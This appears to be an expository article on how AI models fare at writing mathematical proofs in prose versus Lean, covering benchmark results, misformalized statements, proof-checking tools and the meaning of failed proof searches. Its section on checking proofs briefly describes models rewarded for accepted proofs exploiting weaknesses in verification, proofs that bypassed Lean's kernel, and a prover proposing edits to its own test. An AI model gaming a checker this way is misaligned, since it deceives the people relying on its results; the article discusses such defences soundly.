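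*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, which deals with limits, integrals and infinite processes. Half are undergraduate exercises and half come from PhD qualifying exams. The models wrote prose proofs as a separate task, and another model, GPT-5.5, graded them.

In both studies, the models had one attempt per problem in prose, but in Lean they had 64 for FATE and 32 for MA-ProofBench. Each set has 100 problems, so the numbers below are also percentages.

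| Model | Benchmark | Easier set, prose | Easier set, Lean | Harder set, prose | Harder set, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | FATE | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | FATE | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | FATE | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover | FATE | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | MA-ProofBench | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MA-ProofBench | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | MA-ProofBench | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

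GLM-5.1 had the most correct written proofs on MA-ProofBench, but its 3,200 Lean attempts on the undergraduate theorems produced two accepted proofs, both of the same theorem. GPT-5.5 had the best Lean scores in that study, proving 16 of the undergraduate theorems and five of the harder ones with eight attempts at each theorem.

Skill at writing proofs in prose is also a poor predictor of success in Lean. DeepSeek R1 was by far the best of the four FATE models in prose and the only one that proved nothing in Lean. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than GLM-5.1 in prose but better in Lean. Pu and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model knows Mathlib, handles Lean's types and proves the remaining goals.

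Lean experts on the FATE team examined the 71 cases in which R1 had solved a FATE-H problem correctly in prose and then failed in Lean. In 70 of them, R1 used Mathlib theorems that don't exist or misused real ones, and 70 also contained mistakes in the Lean language itself. The Lean code did not depart from the written argument in any of the 71 cases.

In three of 39 such cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's Lean proof departed from the model's own prose argument. One problem was to prove that the sine of 1° is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. The prose correctly derived this from the fact that certain complex numbers are roots of unity. The Lean proof instead relied on the false claim that the real numbers are a finite extension of the rationals.

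Having to write Lean can also make a model's prose proofs worse. When Jiang and colleagues asked R1 for only a prose proof, it solved 43 of the FATE-X problems, compared with 33 when it also had to write Lean. The prose scores in the FATE rows may therefore understate how much mathematics these models can do.

### What makes translation costly?

A written proof usually leaves out steps that its readers can supply. It may divide an equation by x because x is obviously not zero, but in Lean the prover has to prove that. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) mentions such conditions, along with signs, domains and convergence, as easy to leave implicit in analysis. Problem statements also omit assumptions. One MA-ProofBench problem asks for a proof that, in a certain kind of space, a closed convex set always has a point nearest to a given point. This is false for the empty set, so the Lean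 version needs the assumption that the set is not empty.

A model also has to give the exact Mathlib name of each theorem it cites. In one FATE proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 needed the basic fact that the kernel of a group homomorphism is a normal subgroup. It wrote `MonoidHom.ker_normal`, but the Mathlib name is `MonoidHom.normal_ker`. A mathematician would not need to name the fact. The models in this test could not search the library for the right name.

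Some results are missing from Mathlib. When Jiang and colleagues built FATE-X, 38 of its 100 problems needed definitions that the library lacked, an average of 2.4 each. One was for Gorenstein rings, a standard notion in advanced algebra. A mathematician writing on paper can cite a textbook theorem about these rings in half a sentence. In Lean, the prover first has to prove that theorem from the new definition. R1 rarely attempted such general lemmas.

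Types also add work. In Lean, "n is at least 3" is a different statement when n is a natural number than when n is a real number, although a reader would see the same 3 in both. The prover needs a conversion, called a coercion, to get from one to the other. In measure theory, the size of a set can be infinite, so Mathlib gives it a type that includes infinity, while an ordinary integral has a real value. Pu and colleagues found that confusing these two types was the most common type error in their analysis proofs.

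Areas combine several of these difficulties. Consider the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In prose, its area is half the base times the height, or 1/2. In Lean, the triangle is a set of points and its area is the measure of that set. Without a ready-made formula, a prover might proceed as follows:

1. Prove that the triangle consists of exactly the points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1.
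2. Prove that its area equals the integral of 1 − x from 0 to 1.
3. Evaluate the integral.
4. Convert the result from a number that could be infinite to an ordinary real number.

Geometry proofs also take a lot of information from the figure. A writer may state that angle ABC is the sum of angles ABD and DBC because D visibly lies between the two sides. If D lies elsewhere, the equation can fail, so the prover has to derive the position of D from the assumptions. A figure with several circles and intersection points can require many such arguments that a normal written solution would omit.

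### Is the written mathematics really correct?

A correct written proof shows that a model had the necessary argument, but readers may accept some proofs that are wrong. Incorrect proofs rarely include a warning. Of more than 1,700 that Dekoninck and colleagues analyzed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

Some gaps look minor but contain the main difficulty. One FATE-X problem is to prove that no group with 396 elements is simple, which means showing that each one has a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 considered the case in which the group has 99 subgroups of four elements each. It counted 99 × 3 = 297 non-identity elements in these subgroups, which is correct only if no two of them share an element other than the identity. Together with elements it had already counted, this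 made 593, more than the group contains.

The count is valid only if no two of the 99 subgroups share an element besides the identity. Two four-element subgroups can share such an element, and the model never ruled this out. The FATE graders called this step a difficult and essential part of the problem and marked the proof wrong. A hurried reader might have accepted it. If Lean had rejected a translation of this argument, the fault would have been in the mathematics.

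Writing Lean can even help a model detect such an error. In a similar problem about groups with 1,785 elements, R1's formula for the total number of elements counted only those of prime order. While trying to state the formula in Lean, R1 identified the missing elements of composite order and corrected the written argument.

Graders can also reject correct mathematics. In another FATE-X problem, R1 used the standard textbook criterion that an Artinian local ring is Gorenstein if its socle, a particular ideal, has dimension 1. Jiang and colleagues list this as a false statement and say that every response they tested made the same mistake, but the error seems to be the graders'.

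Grading errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between prose and Lean. Even if GPT-5.5 had wrongly accepted half of GLM-5.1's 90 undergraduate proofs, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 correct proofs in prose, compared with one in Lean.

Even perfect translation would leave many problems unsolved. On FATE-X, it would have raised R1's score from 0 to 33, since the other 67 written proofs were wrong or incomplete. Kimina-Prover's score would have risen from 0 to only 3, so the mathematics was clearly that model's main obstacle on those problems.

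Low Lean scores in geometry may also have a mathematical cause. Dekoninck and colleagues examined written proofs of contest problems and found a higher rate of incorrect proofs in geometry than in algebra, combinatorics or number theory. On hard problems, the models often confused angles or the order of points on a line.

### How far have agents closed the gap?

In January 2026, when Aleph Prover had solved 668 of PutnamBench's 672 problems, Logical Intelligence wrote that this "essentially closes the question" of the difference between prose and Lean on the benchmark. This is right as far as scores go, since several agents have now reached a full score, which no system working in prose could beat.

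The comparison sets an agent working in Lean against single attempts in prose, and a system that could check and revise its written proofs might also have scored well above Gemini's 83%. The amount of work also differs greatly. Gemini had at most 64,000 tokens for each written proof, including its reasoning. Aleph needed an average of 26 hours, 33 lemmas and 1,887 lines of Lean for each of the 31 problems it solved in its January run. Translation into Lean had become possible for these problems, but it still took a lot of work.

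Agents can also translate long written arguments into Lean. The agent LEAP formalized part of a solution to Donald Knuth's problem of whether the connections of a certain network can be divided into three closed tours that each visit every point. That part takes about 20 pages in prose, and *LEAP* reports that the Lean version has over 5,000 lines. The agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had gained almost nothing from written proofs in single attempts.

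On Lean-IMO-Bench, the same agent solved every algebra and number theory problem, including the advanced ones. It failed on 18 problems, which were 12 of the 14 geometry problems and six advanced combinatorics problems. Nearly every other system scored zero or close to it in geometry. Kung and colleagues attribute the low geometry scores to the difficulty of formalizing olympiad geometry in Lean without special tools. The combinatorics failures are harder to explain, because they could come from the mathematics, the translation or both.

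The gap is also still wide for single attempts in analysis. Xie and colleagues divided textbook solutions to 3,015 analysis exercises into 26,116 small steps and stated each step as a Lean theorem. To prove a step, a model could assume everything the solution had established before it. The researchers tested models on 280 of the steps and on the 280 complete exercises they came from, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 246 of the steps (88%), but GPT-5.6 Sol proved only 60 of the complete exercises (21%) and Claude Opus 4.8 only 39 (14%).

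Much of this drop could come from the risk of failure compounding across steps. In a single attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 79% chance of proving a step, and the exercises have about nine steps on average. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the chance of proving all nine in one attempt would be 0.79⁹, or about 12%, close to the model's actual rate of 13% for complete exercises. This is only a rough check, because the steps vary in difficulty and a model need not follow the textbook's solution.

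The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may also have hurt the models more on complete exercises, which need longer proofs. The models had no feedback from Lean, so their low rates are weak evidence of what an agent with that feedback could do. All 3,015 exercises have Lean proofs, which Xie and colleagues withheld from the models, so no failure was due to an unprovable statement.

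## Does an accepted Lean proof establish the theorem that was meant?

An accepted proof establishes the formal statement that Lean read, which may not be the theorem anyone had in mind. To be sure that it is, one has to answer three questions:

1. Did Lean's kernel accept the proof?
2. Is the accepted statement the one that the user or the benchmark set?
3. Does that statement mean what the mathematician intended?

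Compiling the file shows only that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. A program can compare the accepted statement with a trusted copy, but it is much harder to check that the statement has the intended meaning, because that meaning exists only in prose or in someone's mind. Auditors have found many misformalizations (formal statements that are not faithful to their written source) in well-known benchmarks.

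### Three errors in PutnamBench

In July 2024, less than half an hour after Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench, David Renshaw pointed out a likely error in B5 of 2008. This is the problem whose answer is the functions x + n and −x + n. The Lean statement introduced the condition on the functions as an argument with a default value. In Lean, a default value is only a convenience for people who later use the theorem and leave that argument out. It does not define anything. A smaller example shows the effect:

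`theorem t (n : ℕ := 2) : n + n = 4`

This means that n + n = 4 for every natural number n, although it looks like a claim about the number 2. The statement of B5 likewise meant that, for any condition, the functions satisfying it are exactly x + n and −x + n. That is false because one can choose a condition that every function satisfies. Adam Topaz soon found another default argument in A2 of 1988.

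A month later, Eric Wieser reported that a few statements contained unintended variables. When a statement uses an undeclared name, such as a single letter, Lean can automatically make it a new variable and put "for every" in front of the statement. Suppose someone wants to state that there are two different real numbers but types R instead of ℝ. The statement then means "for every type R, there are two different elements of R", which is false because some types have only one element.

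A file with an undeclared name can still compile, so the error may go unnoticed until someone tries to prove the statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, recommend switching off the feature that allows this, so that Lean reports the undeclared name.

The third error was in the triangle problem that Wieser had opened first. Its Lean statement defined the area of a triangle as the volume of the smallest convex set containing the three corners. In the plane, Mathlib's "volume" is ordinary area. But the triangles in this problem were in three-dimensional space, where a flat shape has zero volume, so all the areas were zero.

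Wieser mentioned a measure in Mathlib that can give the area of a surface in space. Joseph Myers replied that it would need rescaling and would still be wrong for this statement. The points had a type for which Mathlib defines distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. This puts (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) at a distance of 1 instead of √3, and areas based on such distances are also wrong.

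### The 28 statements corrected during Aleph's runs

Volunteers corrected other statements over the following months. Aleph Prover then found errors in 28 of the 672 problems, about 4%, while trying to prove them. It had both the English and Lean versions of each problem and proposed a correction when the two did not match. People at Logical Intelligence checked each correction by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. This review matters because a prover that can propose changes to its own test needs supervision.

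False statements can't be proved, so they are likely to make up a growing share of the unsolved problems as provers solve the others. When a strong prover keeps failing on a problem with a known solution, the formal statement is worth rereading.

The true number of errors may be higher than 28. An error that makes a problem easier does not stop a prover from solving it, so it is less likely to be noticed.

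### What audits of other benchmarks found

ProofNet is a set of undergraduate textbook exercises stated in Lean. An and colleagues (2026), in *Ground False*, audited 367 of its statements. They used Lean to test whether the statements were provable, had a model compare them with the exercises, and had people review the results. They found 204 (56%) unfaithful to the exercises. Of these, 104 were false, and the other 100 misstated the exercise in some other way.

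One exercise covers both real and complex numbers, but the published Lean version covers only the complex case. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) uses this example to show how easily human reviewers miss such gaps. A proof of the Lean version would be valid but would prove only part of the exercise.

An and colleagues applied the same procedure to six other benchmarks and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. They attribute the spread mostly to how carefully people had selected and checked the statements.

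Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 published versions of five benchmarks other than PutnamBench. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most were warnings about risky patterns. The most common was a division whose denominator might be zero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so a formula that is undefined in a textbook can have a value in Lean.

For 398 of the findings, the checkers certified a fault, for example by finding numbers that make the statement false or by showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Half of these (199) concern axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Neither total can be turned into an error rate, because many problems appear in several of the 13 versions. Automatic checkers also miss most errors of meaning. They certified a fault in only five of the original ProofNet statements, while An and colleagues found 104 to be false.

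Formal Conjectures, the library that supplied many of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, also needs regular correction. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for misformalizations by 2 October 2026, in a library of 3,604 statements. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), the developers' paper on the library, reports 291 fixed cases and 7,559 statements, including small test statements. The two teams evidently count differently, and one statement can need several fixes.

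An audit by Firsching and colleagues of a fixed set of 100 statements from the library is a better guide to the error rate. At least 14 were unfaithful. Of these, seven had a slightly different meaning but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

Even careful experts make mistakes when they formalize theorems. Browning and colleagues reviewed each of their 50 formal statements of *Annals* theorems in depth, then had AI models audit the files three times, twice with Claude Fable 5 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations (22%). The team corrected them before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since.

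For seven more theorems, the published paper itself left out an assumption that the theorem needs. One theorem gives an upper bound for a positive number, and the bound contains the factor log ℓ. If ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and the bound fails, so the theorem must assume that ℓ is at least 2. Most of these omissions were trivial, and a specialist would fill them in without noticing.

In such cases, copying the written theorem exactly would produce a false formal statement. Firsching and colleagues therefore distinguish among translation mistakes, details the source leaves unstated, and errors in the source. Problem 978 on the Erdős website asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)-th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed further conditions, such as k not being a power of two. The website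 now includes these conditions.

### How errors change a proof rate

A false statement lowers a prover's score, because no correct proof of it exists. A statement that has become trivial raises the score. Suppose a share f of a benchmark's statements is false, a share t is trivial, and a prover can solve a share r of the rest. If it solves all the trivial ones, its measured rate is

$$m=(1-f-t)\,r+t.$$

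This is higher than r when r is below t/(f + t), and lower when r is above it. If 10% of the statements are false and 10% are trivial, a prover with r = 20% scores 26%, and one with r = 90% scores 82%. The errors therefore shrink the difference between the two provers from 70 points to 56.

Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with certified faults and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the faulty versions. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. But the provers they tested scored lower on a corrected edition of ProofNet, in which people had repaired statements that were too weak.

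The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. In the ProofNet set that An and colleagues audited, 104 of the 367 statements are false, so no prover could score above 72%. Errors have a much smaller effect in the 100 audited statements from Formal Conjectures. Four of those statements are unprovable and at most two have a trivial proof, so a prover with r = 70% would score 67% or 68%.

### How to check the proof itself

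Checking the meaning of a statement is of little use if the submitted file does not prove that statement. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to get around the checks. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. This is sensible because a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit any weakness in the checking.

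A submission can pass a weak check without proving the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault in older versions of Lean, since fixed, that affected at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including two on PutnamBench. Those proofs had not gone through Lean's normal kernel check.

The manual recommends a series of increasingly strict checks. The table lists them, with the comparison and the second kernel shown separately.

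| Check | What it can detect | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the file | Errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof | Everything the proof builds on |
| List the axioms | Gaps in earlier lemmas, and added assumptions | That the file does not interfere with Lean |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Results that skipped the kernel the first time | That the theorem statement is unchanged |
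| Compare with a trusted copy | A changed statement or definition | The trusted copy and the kernel |
| Use a second kernel | A fault in only one of the kernels | That the kernels do not share a fault |

Checking which axioms the proofs use can change a score considerably. Lwin also tested agents on 100 software verification tasks. In five runs, Lwin's agent satisfied the benchmark's own rule on all 100, but only 88 to 96 of the proofs relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Some of the software projects contained unfinished lemmas, and proofs that used those lemmas inherited the gaps, so the lower count does not mean that the agent cheated.

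To compare a submission with a trusted copy, one can use a program such as SafeVerify. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the program's page in Lean's package index, PutnamBench's maintainers have used it to verify some of the leaderboard entries. SafeVerify takes the original file, with its gaps, and the submitted one. It runs the contents of both through the kernel again and checks three things:

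- The submission contains every original theorem, with the same name and statement.
- The original definitions have not changed.
- The proofs use only the standard axioms.

Comparing the text of the theorem would not be enough, because the wording can stay the same while a definition behind it changes.

Comparator, the program that checks solutions for Lean's public leaderboard, also protects against submissions that tamper with the computer running the check. It builds the submitted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to other files, then exports the finished proof and checks it outside the sandbox. If the solver must also supply an answer, Reservoir's *Comparator* calls for checking that answer too, possibly by a person.

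Comparator can also run nanoda, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes as an independent Lean kernel written in Rust. A second kernel is useful because the official one can have faults. Lean's developers fixed one such fault in July 2026. It could let the official kernel accept a false theorem, and nanoda did not have it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

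De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding such faults. Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels, including nanoda, and a command that checks a project with all of them. Claude models wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so running time is hardly a reason to skip the extra check.

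But people do not always run these tests. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

A trusted copy of the theorem statement is most valuable if someone other than the prover's developers wrote it before the proof existed. The Formal Conjectures library can supply such copies. OpenAI used a statement from it in its Lean proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to Firsching and colleagues, OpenAI changed only the statement's notation and similar technical details. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written one, but a formal proof can be valid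 even if it differs from the written one.

### How to test whether a statement is faithful

When a model writes the formal statement, there may be no trusted copy to compare it with. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had derived from written problems and then proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only an estimated 43% were faithful to the original problem. That estimate is rough, since one person checked 45 examples. For a problem whose answer is 129, one statement claimed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but omits the condition that makes 129 the answer.

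An easy first test is to try to prove or disprove the statement and some simple consequences. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem suggests that the statement is too weak, and a disproof of a known special case suggests that a definition is wrong. More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are tests or basic facts that help validate its definitions, and Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on the library to look for errors. Similar work with the prover Aristotle revealed that the formalization of Erdős problem 480 had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

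If experts have already written a trusted formal version, one can try to prove that it and the new statement imply each other. But any two theorems imply each other, so unrelated statements can pass this test. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib proves both, so a prover can derive each from the other without using the assumption. As provers improve, they can do this for more pairs, which makes this simple test less reliable.

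To avoid such proofs, an earlier program, BEq+, limits how the prover may search, while Li and colleagues' program, SemantEq, limits which steps may appear in the proof. The proof must turn each statement into the other by rearranging the logic, rewriting with equations or equivalences from Mathlib, changing variables, or weakening a statement in certain purely logical ways. For example, x + y = z can be rewritten as y + x = z using Mathlib's theorem that the order of addition does not matter.

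Li and colleagues tested both programs on part of a labeled collection from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), and corrected some of the labels for their test. The full collection contains 3,752 machine translations of written statements, of which people judged 1,142 to be faithful.

A language model can also compare the formal statement directly with the written one. This requires no trusted formal version, but it doesn't prove that the two match. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least nine out of ten. It then compared the verdicts on a random sample with those of three human reviewers. *FormalEvolve* (2026) manually checked 150 ProofNet translations that a model had accepted.

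*FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same model. In one, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it matched each object, assumption and claim in the source with its counterpart in Lean, and a fixed program calculated the verdict from those matches.

The table shows how often each method was wrong. The figures for Zhao and colleagues follow from their corrected labels.

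| Method | Unfaithful among accepted statements | Rejected among faithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 10 of 238 (4%) | 141 of 369 (38%) |
| SemantEq | 0 of 242 (0%) | 127 of 369 (34%) |
| Two model judges (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 of 46 (4%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| Model judge (*FormalEvolve*) | 22 of 150 (15%) | Not measured |
| Direct model judge (Zhao and colleagues) | 75 of 169 (44%) | 0 of 94 (0%) |
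| Part-by-part model judge (Zhao and colleagues) | 46 of 130 (35%) | 10 of 94 (11%) |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the test sets were different. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 206 of the 300 statements were unfaithful, while most of those in Zhang and colleagues' sample were faithful, so the first test gave many more chances to accept an unfaithful one.

The equivalence programs rejected over a third of the faithful statements, but a rejection means only that the program found no permitted proof of equivalence. BEq+ also did much worse on a stress test by Li and colleagues, accepting 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs. SemantEq accepted none of them.

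Li and colleagues also had a language model write the equivalence proofs. With two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs. When they applied SemantEq's rules to the model's proofs, none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs passed, and with the best prompt, 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81%) did. But an equivalence test cannot detect an error in the trusted version, so a translation that repeats the error will pass.

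Model judges can reveal a large gap between the number of translations that compile and the number that are faithful to the original statements. Zhang and colleagues had an agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Of its translations, 198 (87%) compiled, but only 131 (58%) passed both judges. Human reviewers examined all 67 that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority of the reviewers agreed with the judges on 54. The other 13 were faithful, so the judges overstated the gap somewhat.

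The judges' mistakes matter more when the translations are good. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, both newer models. A further review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors. The reviewers were also models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, but Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review procedure against human verdicts.

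A judge's instructions also affect which mistakes it makes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific kinds of error in 92 statements. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a judge can help experts decide what to reread, but it should not reject statements on its own.

Expert judgments, which all these tests use as their standard, are not fully reliable either. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked their 300 statements against a single criterion, they reclassified 56 of the 150 that experts had labeled faithful and none of those labeled unfaithful. Some of the changes may reflect a stricter criterion rather than an oversight.

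Each pair of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the cases. In one disputed case, the translation stated that a map between groups is injective but did not separately state that it is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication. One reviewer accepted the translation and two rejected it, although the map's type in Lean already guarantees that it is a homomorphism.

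## If the prover finds no proof, how likely is the result to be wrong?

A failed proof search is strong evidence against a result only when the prover would almost certainly have proved that result if it were correct. A high score on PutnamBench does not establish this, because the benchmark supplies formal statements that people wrote and checked. Someone grading new mathematics usually has to translate each result into Lean first, and many correct results are never successfully translated.

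Here, "result" means the final claim, such as a theorem or a numerical answer. The result can be correct even if the written proof is flawed.

### From a proof rate to a probability

The statements in PutnamBench are meant to be true, so a proof rate estimates only r, the chance that the prover proves a correct result. Interpreting a verdict also requires q, the share of unchecked results that are correct, and f, the chance that the process accepts a wrong result. Wrong results are accepted mostly when a misformalization turns them into true formal statements. Since the benchmark contains no wrong results to test, a prover could solve all of it and still have any value of f.

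Suppose someone grades 1,000 results, half of them correct, with a process that never accepts a wrong one (f = 0). Pythagoras-Prover (Leang et al.) solved 14% of PutnamBench. At that rate, it would prove 70 of the 500 correct results. The other 430 would remain unproved, along with all 500 wrong ones, so 54% of the unproved results would be wrong, compared with 50% of all results before the search.

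Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any values of q, r and f:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no proof})=\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{proof})=\frac{qr}{qr+(1-q)f}$$

Each numerator is the share of results that are correct and have that outcome, and each denominator is the share of all results with that outcome.

The table gives the chance that a result is correct after a failed search, with f = 0. The two higher proof rates are close to those Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had reached after its $100 run and after all three of its runs up to January 2026.

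| r | 10% correct beforehand | 50% correct beforehand | 90% correct beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 9% | 46% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 0.994 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |

The chance that an unproved result is wrong depends as much on the share of results that are correct as on the prover. If a model is right 90% of the time and the prover can prove 75% of its correct results, a result left unproved is still more likely right than wrong.

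Several agents have now solved all 672 problems. If r were 1, a failed search would mean the result was wrong, but we cannot conclude from 672 successes that r is exactly 1. A prover that fails on one problem in 250 on average would solve all 672 about 7% of the time. Aleph's full score also combines several runs, so a single run would have a lower r.

### Translation lowers the rate

For a result stated in prose, the relevant r is the coverage of the whole checking process, meaning the share of correct results for which it ends in an accepted formal proof. If a is the chance of a faithful translation and s is the chance that the prover then succeeds, coverage is roughly

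$$r=a\times s.$$

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.994, coverage is a × s = 0.795. If half of all results are correct, a result has a 17% chance of being correct after a failed search, compared with 0.6% for the prover alone. The product slightly understates how many correct results are accepted, because an unfaithful version of a correct result may also be provable.

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much translation can vary. Its system solves a problem in prose, translates the problem and answer into Lean, has a model judge whether the translation is faithful, and then looks for a proof. The test used the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American high-school contest. On its first try, a specialized translation model produced statements that the judge accepted for 42% of the problems. This rose to 68% within six tries, and the model needed about 120 tries to reach 100%. GPT-5.6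 Sol reached 66% on its first try and 100% within six.

Combining these shares with a 99.4% prover gives the following figures, assuming that accepted statements are faithful and half the results are correct.

| Translation | Coverage | Chance of being correct if no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized model, one try | 42% | 37% |
| Specialized model, six tries | 68% | 24% |
| Assumed 80% success | 80% | 17% |
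| GPT-5.6 Sol, six tries | 99.4% | 0.6% |

If the process never produces an acceptable statement, the user can see this and set the result aside as untested. An unfaithful statement that looks acceptable is harder to deal with, because the prover may search for a proof of something false when the result is correct, and the user sees only that the search failed.

Even when the Lean statement matches the original problem, Lean's error messages show where a proof failed but not whether the mathematics is wrong. *Magenta* therefore uses a model to classify each failure as a mathematical error or a mistake in the Lean code, and solves the problem again only if the error is mathematical. The distinction matters because many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea, as *MathAdv* (2026) also finds.

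When a prover can prove most correct answers, its failure to find a proof can indicate that an answer is wrong. In one of the *Magenta* tests, a small model gave an initial answer to each of the 30 AIME problems, and the system made repeated, independent attempts to prove each answer. It proved 29, and the remaining answer was wrong.

### Low coverage weakens acceptances too

Suppose the process accepts 2% of wrong results (f = 0.02). Among 500 correct and 500 wrong results, it accepts ten wrong ones. With r = 0.14, it also accepts 70 correct ones, so 87.5% of accepted results are correct. With r = 0.8, it accepts 400 correct ones, so about 98% are.

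The difference is larger when most results are wrong, as they may be when models attempt hard open problems. If only 100 of the 1,000 results are correct, the process accepts 18 wrong ones. With r = 0.14, it also accepts 14 correct ones, so only 44% of the results it accepts are correct. With r = 0.8, that share is 82%.

These examples hold f fixed while r rises. In practice, a stronger prover will also prove more of the true statements that bad translations produce, so f may rise with r. An acceptance then becomes more reliable only if r grows faster than f.

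We can't calculate f, the fraction of wrong results that the process accepts, from a proof rate, but we can measure it by putting known wrong results through the same process. If the process accepts none of 150 independently chosen wrong results, f is below about 2% with 95% confidence.

Leang and colleagues showed how much the check on the statement can matter by switching off *Magenta*'s judge. With the judge, one version of the system returned proofs for 19 of the 30 AIME problems, all with correct answers. Without it, the system returned 11 proofs, five of them with wrong answers. A user who trusted every Lean proof without the judge would have been wrong almost half the time, though the numbers are small.

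### Why a benchmark rate may not carry over

A prover's r depends on the results it has to prove. The best evidence comes from running the same system on several problem sets, as Moalla and colleagues did with their agent h1 and the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The last column uses Bayes' rule, assuming that f = 0 and that half of all results are correct.

| Problem set | Solved | Chance of being correct if no proof |
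|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 598 of 672 (89%) | 10% |
| Research problems with known solutions, from Formal Conjectures | 64 of 100 | 26% |
| FATE-X, algebra at PhD exam level or beyond | 43 of 100 | 36% |

The budgets differed, so difficulty may not explain the whole decline. Still, someone who used the PutnamBench rate to interpret failed proof attempts in PhD-level algebra would be far too confident in rejecting correct results.

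A prover's overall proof rate can also differ greatly from its rate in a particular subject. The agent LEAP solved 70% of Lean-IMO-Bench, but only two of its 14 geometry problems. If half of all results are correct, an unproved result has a 23% chance of being correct at LEAP's overall rate and a 46% chance at its geometry rate.

Familiar wording can raise a benchmark rate as well, as the lower scores on altered miniF2F problems suggest.

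*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether unproved statements are false. GPT-5.1 proposed routine lemmas that seemed to be missing from Mathlib, discarded those it judged wrong, and repaired the rest until they compiled. This produced 4,028 nontrivial formal statements with no known proofs. Seven models then tried to prove each one, with up to two rounds of repair after the first attempt. The best model proved 19%, and all seven together proved 37%.

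Experts then examined 138 statements that all seven models had failed to prove. They proved 107 of them, or 78%. Most of the others lacked an assumption, for example that a function is integrable or a set is not empty.

The 78% figure is only a rough estimate for all the unproved statements, because the experts had search tools and AI assistance that the models lacked, and the sample took up to two statements per Mathlib source file. If that rate holds for all of them, about 86% of the benchmark is provable, as are about 83% of the statements the best single model failed to prove. The task began with formal statements, so none of these failures involved translation from prose.

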